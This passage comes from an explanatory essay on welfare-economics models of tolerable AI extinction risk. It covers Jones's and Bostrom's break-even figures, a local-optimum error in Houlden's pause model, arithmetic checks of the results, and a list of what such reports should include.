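Some models, including Jones's, hold the death rate fixed forever without AI, so they attribute to AI medical progress that would have come anyway. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate after 50 years, the tolerable risk in the base case falls from 29.0% to 19.8%. A modeller who expects no such progress should defend that forecast like any other.

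The most serious mistake is to read a break-even as a recommendation. The table gives the base-case gain at the tolerable risk and at three lower risks. Gains are in discounted years at today's living standard for each person alive at the start.

| Extinction risk | Gain from deploying AI |
|---|---|
| 29% | None |
| 20% | 6.9 years |
| 10% | 14.5 years |
| 1% | 21.4 years |

Each percentage point of risk that safety work removes is worth about nine months of life per person, even when the risk is already below the tolerable level. Jones told SIEPR that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive and that investing in reducing the risk is "really valuable". Bostrom also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

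*Modifying Jones' “AI Dilemma” Model* compares the risks its planner would tolerate with public estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, which have a median of 25%, to consider whether the planner would be content to go ahead with AI as it is. The comparison leaves out the option of making AI safer first.

The same post raises the further problem that society may face the choice more than once. If each of five generations of AI carried a 10% extinction risk and the planner launched all five, the chance of extinction would be 41%. A cutoff for one launch can't simply be reused for the next, because by then people may already have most of the health gain.

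### Checking the calculation

The simple formulas need only a calculator, but models that solve for the best dates usually need a computer search, which can fail. One example is Houlden's pause model, which adds a yearly extinction risk to Jones's simpler model.

Houlden first let the economy grow by 2% a year when the AI isn't running. This makes running it less attractive, since people get richer without it. At a curvature of 1.01, with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

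Houlden then added a pause before deployment. Growth with AI was now 30%, and the yearly risk started at 1%. In one version, a six-month pause reduced the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. This could raise the discounted value of the future by up to 3.27%, but only when curvature was low. In other cases the pause lowered welfare, sometimes by around 0.4%.

In the last version, the planner could choose how long to pause, and the yearly risk fell by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the 10% rate, a five-year pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would cut it to 0.27%. The published table showed no pause at higher values of curvature, which suggested that most planners should deploy AI at once.

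That finding came partly from a coding error. In August 2025, nine months after publishing the post, Houlden added a note that the program had found local optima instead of global ones. A search program typically starts from a guess, tries nearby values and stops when no small change improves the result, so it can miss a better answer further away. Houlden linked to new code that finds worthwhile pauses the first search had missed, but he left the old table in the post, so anyone who copies it will repeat the error.

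A separate calculation supports the correction. With a curvature of 2, a 2% discount rate and a yearly risk that falls by 10% for each year of pause, the best pause is between 14 and 15 years. The planner then runs the AI for about six years, and the total extinction risk is 1.4%, compared with 2.4% without a pause. The pause raises welfare by only about 1%, and any pause from 10 to 20 years does almost as well. Because welfare varies so little across these pauses, a search for the best one can easily stop too early, and its exact length deserves little confidence.

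The same equations give a gain of about 0.07% from a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.95%. Houlden reports a loss at this curvature, so his six-month figures may also need rechecking.

A modeller can catch most errors of this kind by starting the search from several different points and by calculating welfare on a coarse grid of possible answers. Testing a special case that has an exact formula also helps. A reader who rebuilt Bostrom's timing model found a misprinted waiting time this way.

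Some errors remain even after a perfect search, and rough arithmetic is the best way to catch them. In Jones's 2025 baseline, optimal spending is 15.8% of national income a year for ten years. At an income of about $85,000 per person, that is roughly $134,000 each over the decade. The spending can remove at most half a percentage point of extinction risk, which is worth $50,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model appears to measure the value of life in single years of income and the spending in ten-year periods. Unless there is another explanation, the 15.8% is far too high, and so is the 8% average from the simulations, which use the same equation.

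### What to report

A reader should be able to find the following in any report of a tolerable risk:

- whether the alternative to deploying AI now is never deploying it or deploying it later, and how fast safety research would reduce the risk in the meantime
- life expectancy with and without AI, in years, alongside the death rates that represent it
- when the health gain arrives, and what ordinary medicine would achieve by then
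- whose welfare counts, and the discount rate before and after any adjustment for births
- the growth rates, the curvature and the value of a year of life
- the tolerable risk with no health gain, next to the main result
- the range used for each input, the reason for it, and the results when several inputs change together
- the probability of each possible health gain, and whether the extinction risk is higher when the gain is larger
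- the gain or loss at several plausible levels of extinction risk, as well as the break-even
- the version of the paper, the code, and how the modeller checked the results
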